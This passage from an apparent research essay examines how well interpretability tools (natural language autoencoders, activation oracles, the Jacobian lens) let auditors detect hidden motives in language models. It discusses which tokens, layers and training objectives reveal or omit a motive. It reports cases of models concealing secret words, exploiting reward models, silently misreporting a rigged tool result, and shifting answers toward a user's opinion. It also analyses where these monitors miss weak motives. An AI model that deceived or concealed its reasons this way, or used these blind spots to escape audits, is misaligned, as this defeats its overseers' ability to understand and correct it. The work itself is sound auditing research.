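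The multilayer NLA still has to reconstruct only layer 24. Its verbaliser can pick up a consideration that is strong at layer 12 and gone by layer 24, but training rewards mentioning it only if that helps reconstruct layer 24. Bazzani and Mossing tried two ways of making the reconstructor rebuild layers 8, 12, 16 and 20 as well, and neither showed a clear benefit. They don't explain why. The reason may be that the verbaliser has to fit information about five layers into only 150 tokens.

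### Which token

How often the aim of exploiting reward models appeared also varied by token, and it appeared most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. This is a sensible place to look for motives in general, because the model has read the whole request by then but has not begun its response. Some considerations, though, appear only once the model is writing.

In one test, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code-running tool, which the experimenters had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to deception in the readout for the token where Claude misreported the result, but none in the readouts for the tokens leading up to it. They concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy as it wrote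 and had not planned to deceive. Someone who read only the readout for that one token might well have concluded that it had planned to. A thought can appear in the readouts of just as few tokens when the model also puts it into words. In the blackmail test, even the tokens next to Claude's written remarks about being tested had readouts that did not mention testing.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* measures how common useful tokens are. It used the four open models with released NLAs to generate a readout for every token of every transcript, about 4.7 million readouts in all. The transcripts contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the model, lies the model told, or a secret word it was concealing. Another model judged whether each readout was about the threat an auditor would be looking for. On three of the four datasets, between 1.3% and 30%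 of the readouts were about the threat. On the fourth, the figure was 68% to 86%, but the prompt in that dataset told the model to guard an access code, so a readout could count as relevant even when nobody was attacking the model.

The clearest results come from twelve models that each hid one of three words (moon, ship or snow). The readouts named the right word at 14% to 27% of positions. The prompts asking for the secret were the same for every word, and at positions in those prompts the readouts named the model's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time. Because the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations, not from the verbaliser reconstructing the nearby text and guessing from that. The verbalisers had also been trained on the original models, before anyone taught those models to keep secrets.

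If 14% of positions name the secret, an auditor who reads 50 tokens at random will almost certainly find at least one that does. At the lowest rate in the study, 1.3%, the chance that all 50 miss is about 52%. A secret word is probably close to the best case for the auditor, because these models were trained only to hint at the word and withhold it. A preference that slightly favours an answer would probably appear in readouts at far fewer tokens.

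Auditors can improve their odds of getting a relevant readout by choosing which token positions to read. The researchers compared 13 signals that a model produces as it reads, such as how uncertain it is about the next word, with a simple ranking based on the structure of the chat, meaning who is speaking and where the token falls in the turn. The structural ranking beat the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of dataset and model. Success was defined as getting at least one readout about the threat. On three of the four datasets, reading the top 5% of positions retained 95.8% of the success rate of reading every position.

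This is a large saving, but the ranking was trained on transcripts in which a judge had already labelled the relevant readouts, and an auditor looking for an unknown motive has no such labels. Each dataset also puts its threat in a fixed part of the conversation, whereas an unknown motive may appear wherever it becomes relevant, such as the one step of a long coding session where two options are nearly equal.

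### Averaging over tokens

Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens made secret words harder to recover but made an invented record easier to detect. A simple model shows why both can happen.

Suppose that each activation in a window of $w$ tokens contains unrelated content of typical size $\sigma$, and that this content varies independently from token to token. Averaging reduces it to $\sigma/\sqrt{w}$. A signal of strength $a$ that is present at every token keeps its strength, so its size relative to the unrelated content becomes

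$$\frac{a}{\sigma/\sqrt{w}} = \sqrt{w}\,\frac{a}{\sigma}.$$

If the signal is present at only one of the tokens, averaging reduces it to $a/w$, and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{a/w}{\sigma/\sqrt{w}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{w}}\,\frac{a}{\sigma}.$$

Averaging over a window of 64 tokens makes the widespread signal stand out eight times more clearly and the narrow one only an eighth as clearly. Real tokens share a topic and a style, which don't average out, so the actual gains will be smaller. The secret word behaved like the narrow signal, and the model's representation that it was making up a record behaved like the widespread one.

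An ordinary NLA is trained only on single activations, so part of the loss could come from its unfamiliarity with averages. Bazzani and Mossing therefore trained a multiscale NLA. Three-quarters of its training examples were activations from single tokens, and the rest were averages over 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens. When activations were averaged over wide windows, it recovered secret words and injected concepts more often than the multilayer NLA without this training. It also recovered secret words more often from single tokens, which Bazzani and Mossing can't explain.

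In another version, the verbaliser received the usual activations plus a weighted average of all the earlier ones at layer 24, with weights learned during training rather than set equal. This helped it identify the period in which a passage of prose was written, but made little difference to the other tests.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried giving the verbaliser the activations of 12 consecutive tokens without averaging them. Its readouts then copied much more of the text, with the longest matching stretch averaging 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. Copying helps because the last few words carry a lot of information about an activation. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of text, without a readout, reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for this NLA. They saw no major harm in their test scores, but an auditor already has the text, and a readout that repeats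 it has less room for anything else.

The right window of tokens for detecting a secondary motive depends on how much of the reply the motive affects, which the auditor doesn't know in advance. A wish to please the user might affect the whole reply, in which case averaging would help, or it might matter only at the word where the model commits to "yes". Reading the same passage with several window widths would cover both cases and still take much less compute than reading every token.

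### Information that resists words

Even if an auditor has found the right layer and token, the motive may be in a form that no sentence captures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. The model may be unable to state the trigger, even though researchers can detect it with tools that analyse activations mathematically. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether an NLA would reveal it, but say this problem doesn't seem to have held back their audits so far. That is only mildly reassuring, because an auditor who relies on readouts would rarely notice a motive that readouts can't express.

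A verbaliser trained on a model's activations may be able to report something about the model that the model itself cannot. Bazzani and Mossing found examples of this. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, passages from old books, and essays in English by writers from several countries, and asked for the blogger's age group, the period of the book or the essayist's native language. They had removed documents that gave the answer away. They then asked Qwen the same questions but replaced each document with NLA readouts of its activations. Across 32 wordings of the questions, Qwen was almost always more accurate with the readouts than with the documents.

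So the activations held information that Qwen had trouble using when asked directly. The verbaliser could put some of it into English, but it might have done part of the inference itself. Readouts have less to add with Claude Opus 4.8, which answered much better than Qwen from the documents alone.

### The part of an activation that a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of an activation that a model can report. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured how a small change to an activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, shifts the final-layer state at that token and at every later token $t'$. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

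$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying an activation by the matrix $J_\ell$ and applying the model's normal output step gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The top tokens are the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Because $J_\ell$ is averaged over many contexts, these words reflect what the model is generally ready to talk about rather than what one particular prompt makes it say. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Unlike an NLA, it outputs a ranked list of single tokens.

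Each token in the vocabulary has a direction in the activations that raises that token's score. The J-space consists of the activations formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

This small part nevertheless controls what the model reports. When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and name it, it said soccer, but after they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it said rugby. They had chosen these directions for their effect on words, so this result alone proves little. They therefore also built a representation of each concept without the lens, using the activations that followed prompts such as "Tell me about" a given thing. They split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space held a median of 6% to 7%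 of the variance. Swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in 5%, and in none once the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

The result was similar but less extreme for multi-step reasoning. The researchers used questions with an unstated middle step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping the J-space part of the middle step's representation changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest of the representation did so in 28% of trials, which fell to 6% when the researchers blocked the route through the J-space.

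### Information that a model uses without reporting

A model can also use information that never enters the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages with lines of roughly equal length. To continue such a passage, a model must track how many characters it has written. Claude broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readings. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked Claude for the length, it answered 46. Numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. The pattern held across eleven passages.

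In other cases the information is in the J-space, but the task doesn't depend on its being there. When Claude read a Spanish passage, the J-lens showed the word "Spanish" whatever the task. Swapping that word for "French" changed Claude's answer about which language the passage was in, and changed its choice of a famous author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

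Motives could fall on either side of this division. A model that weighs whether to flatter a user is doing the kind of reasoning that runs through the J-space. A habit of agreeing, built over millions of training examples, might work more like line breaking. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token across a wide band of layers, and found that Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text, while its accuracy on multi-step questions fell to near zero. Noticing that a user holds a strong opinion looks more like classifying sentiment than answering a multi-step question. They did not test sycophancy, so this is a guess, but it would explain how a user's opinion could sway an answer without the model being able to report this influence.

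Asking the model about a motive can also change what its activations contain. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude the same passage after two different questions. When Claude had to predict the next word, it chose an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the J-lens readings. When it was asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions. An auditor who adds a question about motives to the prompt may therefore bring a consideration into the J-space that wasn't there when the model gave its original answer. Activation oracles avoid this because the auditor saves the activation first and then asks a different model about it. However, this also means the question can't make the original model represent the information in a more readable form.

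The implications for NLAs are uncertain. Their training rewards rebuilding the whole activation, and at least 90% of its variance lies outside the J-space, which encourages the verbaliser to describe things that the target model couldn't report. But the verbaliser begins as a copy of the target, so it may most easily describe what the target could already report. Much of what lies outside the J-space also seems to be grammatical and other low-level information, which would take up space in a readout without helping an auditor identify motives.

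### Objections to the workspace findings

The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain broadcasts a small selection of information to many processes at once, which makes it available for speech and deliberate thought. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a response from two of the theory's developers, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, during which the work changed, partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues concede that the comparison with the brain is incomplete. For example, the brain's workspace relies on signals that loop back, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction. An auditor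 needs to know only which information the model can report and which it uses, not whether Claude has anything like a conscious workspace.

A more serious problem is that the lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Either those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or they do and the lens can't read it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by blending the embeddings of two country names, such as France and China. In the early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it settled sharply on one country or the other. This measurement doesn't use the lens, and the change occurs at the same depth where the lens's readings become intelligible. That supports the view that the model's processing changes there, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers hold nothing the model could put into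 words. Bazzani and Mossing found that NLAs read secret words better from early layers, which is a reason for caution, although the two teams studied different models.

The lens also reads only single tokens. Swaps worked well for countries and badly for number words, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a way that doesn't match the tokens. Motives may not match single tokens either. "Keep the user happy" is four words, and a list that contains only "happy" could have many other meanings.

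*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends the method to phrases. If the J-lens gives the token "black", the system has the model complete it using the prompt as context, which might produce "black hole" and "black coffee". It then estimates the activation each phrase should produce and compares that with the real one. The researchers tested five open models on 2,400 sentences that depend on an unstated phrase. On average, the right phrase reached the top ten at some layer in 36.6% of cases with the J-lens and 54.5% with a related lens. When the researchers added the right phrase to the list of candidates themselves, the figure was 80% to 99%.

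The main difficulty is therefore thinking of the right phrase rather than recognising it. An auditor who already has a specific suspicion can add it to the list. Gong and colleagues also found considerations that the output didn't show. A model gave the same answer, that Noor was the youngest, to a consistent puzzle and to a version that contradicted itself. For the contradictory version, however, the top phrase was "contradiction between the statements", so the model had apparently detected the problem even though its answer didn't show it.

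### Unwritten steps in mathematics

Mathematics is a useful test of whether readouts can follow a model's reasoning, because the steps are known and the model can be made to answer without writing them down. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. On the J-lens, 21, 42 and 49 rose together at first and separated about 71% of the way through the model. The value 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 a little later, and 49 only in the final layers. An NLA that reads one layer would capture only one stage of this calculation. At the usual two-thirds depth, that stage would be just before 21 stood out clearly.

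Bazzani and Mossing used 4,913 harder problems from a standard collection and had Qwen3-8B give its answer immediately. They read the activations at the last token before the answer, sampled five readouts for each problem, and counted a success if a judge found that any of them mentioned a technique the model could plausibly have used. The judge saw the problem and the answer, so the test can show that a technique fits but not that the model used it.

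NLAs for larger open models have the same difficulty with school competition problems. Their readouts often include the number the model is about to write, but usually among several others. Some name a sensible method, but few contain steps that lead coherently to the answer, and almost none reveal the mistake behind a wrong answer. Even the best examples are hard to interpret, because a verbaliser that has roughly inferred the problem and the coming answer could fill in the steps itself. Readouts that explain why a model agreed with a user are hard to interpret for the same reason, since the verbaliser can often make up a plausible explanation from the topic and the answer.

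## Why training may leave a minor motive out

The verbaliser may leave out the user's opinion about private firms even if the activation that an auditor reads contains it in a form that English can express. An NLA's training rewards readouts that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation, and it limits their length to under 500 tokens in the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and to 150 in those of Bazzani and Mossing. Within that limit, training should favour the phrases that contribute most to the reconstruction.

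### What a mention is worth

Some invented numbers show how large the disadvantage of a minor motive could be. Assume that an activation is a sum of components, one for each property of the text or consideration in the model, and that the components vary independently and point in perpendicular directions. Assume also that every mention takes up the same space and lets the reconstructor recover that component exactly. If component $i$ accounts for a share $v_i$ of the variance, the reconstructor loses that share whenever the readout omits it, so

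$$\text{FVE} = \sum_{i\ \text{mentioned}} v_i.$$

| Component | Share of variance | FVE if the readout mentions this and everything above it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Topic | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Last few words | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Tone | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| A detail of the topic | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| The user's opinion as a reason to agree | 0.01 | 0.71 |

The other 0.29 belongs to components that are tiny or hard to put into words. If a readout has room for only five mentions, the best readout ends with the topic detail and reaches an FVE of 0.70. Replacing that detail with the motive lowers the FVE to 0.68. Mentioning the motive adds at most 0.01, and less if the reconstructor only partly recovers the motive's component.

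Principal component analysis, a much older way of compressing data, follows the same rule. It keeps a few directions and discards the rest, and *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that the directions that minimize squared reconstruction error are also those with the greatest variance. An NLA compresses activations into sentences, so the equivalence isn't exact, but its training similarly favors keeping what varies most. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) warns that reconstruction objectives in general can reward details that are irrelevant to what an autoencoder's user wants to know, including noise.

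In the table, facts about the text displace the motive, rather than other motives. Even the dominant motive may not account for more variance than the topic does, so the argument leaves open that an NLA could omit the dominant motive as well as the secondary ones.

The assumption of independence is certainly false. If a model tends to agree whenever a user states an opinion, the reconstructor can already infer that tendency from a readout that mentions the opinion, so adding a phrase about it does not improve the reconstruction. Overlap can also make a readout more likely to include a motive. A phrase like "flattering reply to an opinionated researcher" conveys topic, tone and motive together, so including the motive takes almost no extra space.

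The 1% is also an average over many activations, whereas training scores each readout on the activation it describes. Suppose a motive is present in a fraction $p$ of activations, and its component there has squared length $a^2$, measured as a share of the total variance. On average it accounts for $p(1-p)a^2$ of the variance, but mentioning it in the readout of an activation that contains it reduces the error by $(1-p)^2a^2$. With $p = 0.02$ and $a^2 = 0.20$, the average is only 0.004, but the reduction is 0.19, nearly as much as for the topic in the table. Training therefore rewards mentioning a rare motive that is strong when it appears, and the motives at risk of being left out are those that are weak in the activation being described.

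Training may leave out a constant motive for a different reason. With $p = 1$, both quantities are zero. If a general tendency to please users left the same trace in every activation, the reconstructor could add that trace without any mention of the tendency in the text, however strongly it affected the model's answers. In practice the tendency is probably stronger in conversations than in web pages, but then the reconstructor could infer it from the phrase "conversation with an assistant".

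The warm start also selects features, but by how useful they are for predicting what comes next rather than by variance. Bazzani and Mossing's version has Claude Sonnet 4.6 list only the two or three most useful features of a text, compared with four or five in the original recipe. Usefulness for prediction is closer to influence on the output than variance is, but Claude guesses it from the text alone. A minor motive that the text doesn't suggest is unlikely to be among the two or three features listed, and the penalty then discourages the verbaliser from moving far from such lists.

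In the real training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues base the verbaliser's reward on the logarithm of the error. The logarithm changes the size of the rewards but not which of two readouts of the same activation scores higher, so a readout that mentions the topic detail still scores higher than one that mentions the motive.

### A small component can decide the output

The layers after an activation don't treat its components equally. To a first approximation, the push towards an answer is

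$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the size of component $i$ and $w_i$ is how strongly the later layers respond to it. The reconstruction error depends on the $x_i$ and ignores the $w_i$. Take the earlier case in which the user's opinion raised the probability of agreement from 38% to 57% and so reversed the answer. If the opinion carries 1% of the variance and the later layers respond to it strongly, a readout that omits it loses 0.01 of FVE and misses the consideration that settled the matter.

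Something like this happens in real models. The J-space is the small part of an activation that Claude can report. In its summary of the J-space experiments, Anthropic notes that patterns there drive Claude's performance on reasoning tasks despite being smaller than other representations. The experiments concern countries, sports and animals, and nobody has measured the variance of a motive such as a wish to please. But the experiments show that FVE is a poor guide to how much of a behavior's cause a readout has captured.

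One could instead train on the model's output. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares training a module to reproduce the model's activations with training it to reproduce the probabilities of the model's answers. It uses posts whose writers ask whether they were in the wrong, and adds a suggestion to some of the prompts. Under the output objective, the penalty for omitting a consideration depends on how far it moves those probabilities, so the module would be penalized for omitting a small but decisive component. It would still not be penalized for omitting a motive whose effect something else in the model would fully replace, because the probabilities would stay the same.

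Training could also require readouts to distinguish between similar activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that training scores each readout against a single activation and never tests whether it rules out similar ones. If a listener had to use the readout to choose between two activations that differed in one detail, the readout would have to convey that detail. Training an NLA on pairs of prompts with and without the user's opinion would therefore reward it for mentioning the opinion. But someone would have to think of the opinion to build the pairs, which gives up some of the advantage of a method that needs no questions.

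### What readouts gain and lose during training

If the variance argument is right, longer training should improve the reconstruction while removing some useful information from the readouts. Bazzani and Mossing looked for this effect by scoring their NLAs throughout 500 training updates and averaging the results over 12 runs, three for each of four recipes. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 updates, but the scores diverged after that.

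| What the readouts had to reveal | After the first 100 updates | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Little change | The information may be absent |
| A blogger's age group | Little change | The information may be absent |
| A plausible method for a mathematics problem | Decline | The information is present but training doesn't reward it |
| The period in which a book was written | Decline | The information is present but training doesn't reward it |
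| A secret word | Improvement for most of training | Training rewards it, and the NLA is still learning |
| An injected concept | Improvement for most of training | Training rewards it, and the NLA is still learning |

The declines are the best evidence for the variance argument. The readouts contained the information more often at update 100 than at update 500, so the activations must have held it and the verbaliser must have been able to express it. Meanwhile, reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that phrases more useful for reconstruction displaced the information, with copying the original text as an extreme case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw their readouts sometimes quote the context. They trained on contexts too long to fit in a readout, so the readouts could not copy everything but could still copy the end.

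A decline could have other explanations. Writing quality gets worse during NLA training, which would lower scores more when the judge is looking for a coherent mathematical method than when it is looking for one word. The mathematics score also counts any method the model could plausibly have used, so if early readouts included plausible guesses and later ones dropped them, a falling score might be partly an improvement. This is less of a concern for books, where the right period is known. A 150-token limit also makes space tighter than it would be in the Claude NLAs.

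Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the scores are flat because the activations contain little to report. The hint test is about what the model would have answered without the hint, and a model has no obvious need to represent that while answering. Even Claude Opus 4.8 was much worse at inferring a blogger's age from the text than at inferring a book's period. Giving the verbaliser more layers and tokens didn't raise the hint or age score, as one would expect if the information were missing. But a score could also stay flat because training never rewarded reporting the information.

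Secret words and injected concepts count against the simplest version of the argument, because both appeared in readouts more often as training went on, even though neither is a summary of the text. They may be rare but strong signals, with a high value in the activations that contain them. If so, the verbaliser would need training time to learn to report them, because it learns by comparing its own attempts.

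For a weak motive, that comparison is noisy. Suppose that four of eight readouts mention a motive worth 0.01, and that other differences between readouts shift the FVE by about 0.03. The difference between the two groups' averages then has a standard error of

$$0.03\sqrt{\tfrac14+\tfrac14} \approx 0.021,$$

or twice the effect. About 18 such activations would bring the error down to half the effect. That is few for a common motive and may be many for a rare one. More often, none of the eight readouts would mention the motive, and training can't reinforce a phrase that the verbaliser never tries.

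Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got more encouraging results. As FVE rose, NLAs of three Claude models scored higher on five tests, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. But they concede that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests. Information that is easy to get from the text is likely to be prominent in the activation too, so the tests provide little evidence about whether NLAs capture minor considerations.

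Researchers also tracked a less obvious piece of information: the aim of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit reward models. They counted terms related to this aim in readouts from the start of the assistant's turn in nine prompts, at different stages of the NLA's training. Mentions generally became more common, with an unexplained spike about halfway through. The spike may come from counting matching words, which is a crude measure. If it is real, the last version of an NLA isn't necessarily the best one for finding a given motive, and an auditor might benefit from reading the output of some earlier versions too.

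Changing the reward can also change what the readouts omit. Bazzani and Mossing trained some finished NLAs for another 50 updates with a second reward, in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored each readout's accuracy by comparing its claims with the text so far and several possible continuations. Under the judge's instructions, claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state, neither raised nor lowered the score. Readouts became more accurate about the text but mentioned injected concepts less often, while the other scores showed no meaningful loss. Because a readout has a limited number of words, this reward favors using them for things the judge can check rather than for an unspoken motive, which it can't.

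### How much low-value content gets through

Readouts do contain minor themes. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude answered 42. The readouts referred to the reward for even numbers, to a suspicion that this was an alignment test, and to both odd and even answers as options. These considerations are unlikely to have all had equal effects. However, the formula and the request made up almost all of the short prompt, so there was little else for the readouts to mention instead of a minor motive.

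In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much individual details contribute to the reconstruction score by replacing each of 1,517 specific claims in the readouts of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with a false alternative. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, only 4.2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.02. Many of these details are probably missing from the activation, and the method undercounts, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the result is consistent with the reconstruction depending mainly on the gist.

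It also shows that the competition for space isn't very strict. If training removed every phrase that earned less than 0.02, those readouts would contain hardly any specific claims, yet they are full of them. A motive worth 0.01 could therefore appear in a readout, but the reward would do little to keep it there or ensure it was right.

A verbaliser can also fail for reasons other than limited space. In an artificial marketplace, Dingeto built every text by filling the slots of a fixed template, so the readout had to include something about each slot. A probe could recover some of the slots from the activations 55% to 72% of the time, but the readouts gave them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time, even though they had room for the information. This was a toy model, and its readouts misstated the slots instead of omitting them.

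### How strong a consideration has to be

The direct test would be to put two motives into a model at known strengths, weaken one of them in steps, and count how often it appears in the readouts. No published experiment appears to have done this. The claim that only dominant motives appear in readouts is therefore inferred from the training objective and supported by indirect tests.

Bazzani and Mossing's injected concepts come fairly close. They added a vector for each of 58 concepts to the running state at layer 12 while Qwen3-8B read 48 documents, and had a judge decide whether each readout mentioned the concept. They also repeated the test with vectors of different sizes. In the standard version, though, the vector is as long as a typical activation at that layer. If the vector is perpendicular to the original activation and $\alpha$ is its relative length, its share of the squared length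 of the result is

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the share is 50%, so the standard score measures whether an NLA detects a concept as large as everything else in the activation combined. A 1% share corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.1. Later layers will change these shares before the NLA reads layer 24, but the low end of the range is clearly the one that matters for secondary motives.

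Fraser-Taliente and colleagues weakly steered Claude Opus 4.6 towards or away from the idea that it was being tested, a consideration auditors care about, using vectors about a tenth as long as a typical activation. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards the idea increased the share of transcripts whose readouts mentioned it, and steering away reduced that share. In three evaluations from an earlier audit, mentions fell steadily as they steered away more strongly. So how often readouts mention a consideration can change gradually with its strength, with no obvious threshold below which mentions disappear.

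This is good evidence against an all-or-nothing rule, but it doesn't show how often a 1% component would be mentioned. The researchers added the vector at every layer, so its effects could build up to much more than 1%. They also counted a transcript if any of its 50 sampled readouts mentioned testing. If each readout independently has a 1% chance of mentioning it, the transcript has a 39% chance of being counted, and at 5% that rises to 92%. A consideration can therefore be missing from nearly every readout and still be counted in many transcripts. Steering may also change what Claude writes as well as how the verbaliser describes it.

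Research on whether models can themselves report injected concepts also tends to use strong signals. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) built each vector from the change in an activation when the model is asked about a concept. Gemma-3-27B reported the concepts most often when the researchers injected the vector at layer 37 and at four times its original size, whereas an ordinary consideration is not amplified in this way.

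*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* combined the activations of three words in one vector. It took word pairs with the same relation, such as man/king and woman/queen, then added the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracted the one for "man". With activations from the words themselves, 80% to 87% of readouts named the target, here "queen". They named "woman" and its counterparts 45% to 78% of the time and "king" and its counterparts 27% to 34% of the time, although both had the same weight. They almost never named the subtracted word. The target was the most frequent word even though none of the three activations stood for it alone. Two motives might similarly come out as a description of their combination, such as "polite agreement", from which an auditor would have trouble recovering either. Because the weights never varied, the experiment can't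 show how weak a component has to be before readouts stop naming it.

Subtraction may offer a way around the variance problem. An auditor could run the same prompt with and without the user's opinion, then subtract the second activation from the first. Most of the topic and style should cancel, so a component with 1% of the original variance could make up much of what is left. The verbaliser was not given such differences in its ordinary training, but it evidently works on sums and differences of single words.

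### What an oracle leaves out

The variance argument doesn't apply to an activation oracle's question-and-answer training, because the oracle doesn't have to reconstruct the activation. Suppose the question is whether the user thinks private firms have too much influence. An oracle that guesses gives the right answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$. If it learns to read the opinion from the activation and reaches 95%, the loss falls to 0.05. The loss falls by the same amount whether the opinion accounts for 1% of the variance or 30%, provided the oracle can read it equally well.

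What an oracle omits depends on the questions it is asked. Training doesn't reward it for mentioning the user's opinion when the question is about tone. If no training question resembles "Did the model agree in order to please the user?", the oracle also isn't directly trained to find the answer, however prominent that answer is in the activations. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their auditing tasks require the oracle to go well beyond its training data.

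An open question such as "Why did the model agree?" may bring back some of the bias towards prominent reasons. The training data pairs each question with a single, usually short answer. An oracle trained this way will probably give only the most likely reason, even if the activation supports two. Nobody seems to have tested this for motives, but it would take little work to ask about each suspected reason separately and compare the answers.

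Whether a readout reveals a motive might also depend on how the auditor phrases the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked their oracles about cases in which a model had deliberately given a poor answer. Replacing "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether ethical concern lay behind the answer could shift the score by as much as ten percentage points. They trained the oracles on only one narrow set of questions, which probably made the scores more sensitive to wording.

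Training on other tasks can also make an oracle ignore the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles first to reproduce the text before an activation, then to answer questions. After two or three million examples of reproducing text, the oracles ignored the question in a test about hints and tried to reproduce the text. The original activation oracles learned context prediction from web text alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* considers adding text that the target model wrote, which seems a better source for learning about motives that arise while a model is answering.

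*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also found that oracles did slightly better when given the activation at a higher strength. Higher strength helps the oracle attend to the activation as a whole, but it scales the topic and the motive by the same factor. A motive that accounts for 1% of the variance still accounts for 1% afterwards, and only a question about the motive directs the oracle to it.

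## Whether a readout says which motive moved the output

A readout can mention the user's opinion about private firms and the model's agreement in the same sentence without indicating whether one led to the other. To find out, an auditor has to know what the model would have answered if the user had not stated his opinion. That requires a second run of the model without the opinion, and NLA training never compares two such runs.

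### Pressure, answer and change of answer

Sood ran each model with and without the opinion and tested whether readouts from the run with the opinion could predict how the two answers compared. The study audited released NLAs for two small open models, one Qwen and one Gemma. Besides the 32 claims preceded by a user's biography and opinion, Sood sampled 200 questions per run from international opinion surveys and applied three kinds of pressure to them: a persona who preferred one option, a statement that most people had chosen that option, and four earlier questions whose answers were all the same letter. Sood left out survey questions with a correct answer, because a model that changes its answer to such a question may be correcting a mistake. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

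The NLA read one activation per trial, at the last token of the prompt that contained the pressure, before the model started its answer. Sood trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the readouts and tested it on questions it had not seen. On the survey questions, it predicted the model's answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98. It identified the option that the pressure favoured with an AUROC of at least 0.81 where there was enough data to measure this. Its AUROC for detecting whether the pressure had changed the answer was only 0.58 to 0.60, compared with about 0.50 when the labels were shuffled.

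Even the small margin above 0.50 may not come from the readouts. Only a move to the favoured option counts as a change, so the answer alone gives some information about whether it changed. The table compares several ways of predicting a change.

| Source of the prediction | AUROC with a persona | AUROC with "most people chose" |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | 0.601 | 0.577 |
| The model's answer alone | 0.616 | 0.579 |
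| Probe on one dimension of the activation | 0.490 | 0.765 |
| Probe on the activation | 0.683 | 0.859 |

The readouts did no better than the answer alone, while a probe on the same activations did better than both. Sood concludes that the information was in the activations but missing from the readouts.

A rough calculation suggests that the 0.859 is less impressive than it looks. Suppose each question has four options and the pressure favours one at random. In 25% of trials, it then favours the answer the model would have given anyway. The statement about most people changed the Qwen model's answer in 23% of trials, so pressure and answer agree in 48% of trials, and the pressure made the difference in slightly fewer than half of those. When the two agreed, an auditor with perfect readouts of both would still be close to guessing whether the pressure had changed the answer.

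But someone who predicted a change whenever the two agreed would get a good AUROC. Every trial with a changed answer shows agreement, and only 25 of the other 77 in every hundred do, which gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac12\left(1 + 1 - \tfrac{25}{77}\right) \approx 0.84.$$

This is close to the probe's score, so the probe may have detected only that the model's answer matched the majority's, not that the majority had changed it. The classifier on the readouts can't easily check for such a match, because it adds up evidence from separate words and the two answers may be mentioned in different places. Sood acknowledges that the classifier misses anything that takes more comprehension than adding up this evidence. The study controls for the answer alone, but not for whether it matches the one the pressure favored, so the gap between probe and readout could come partly from the classifier.

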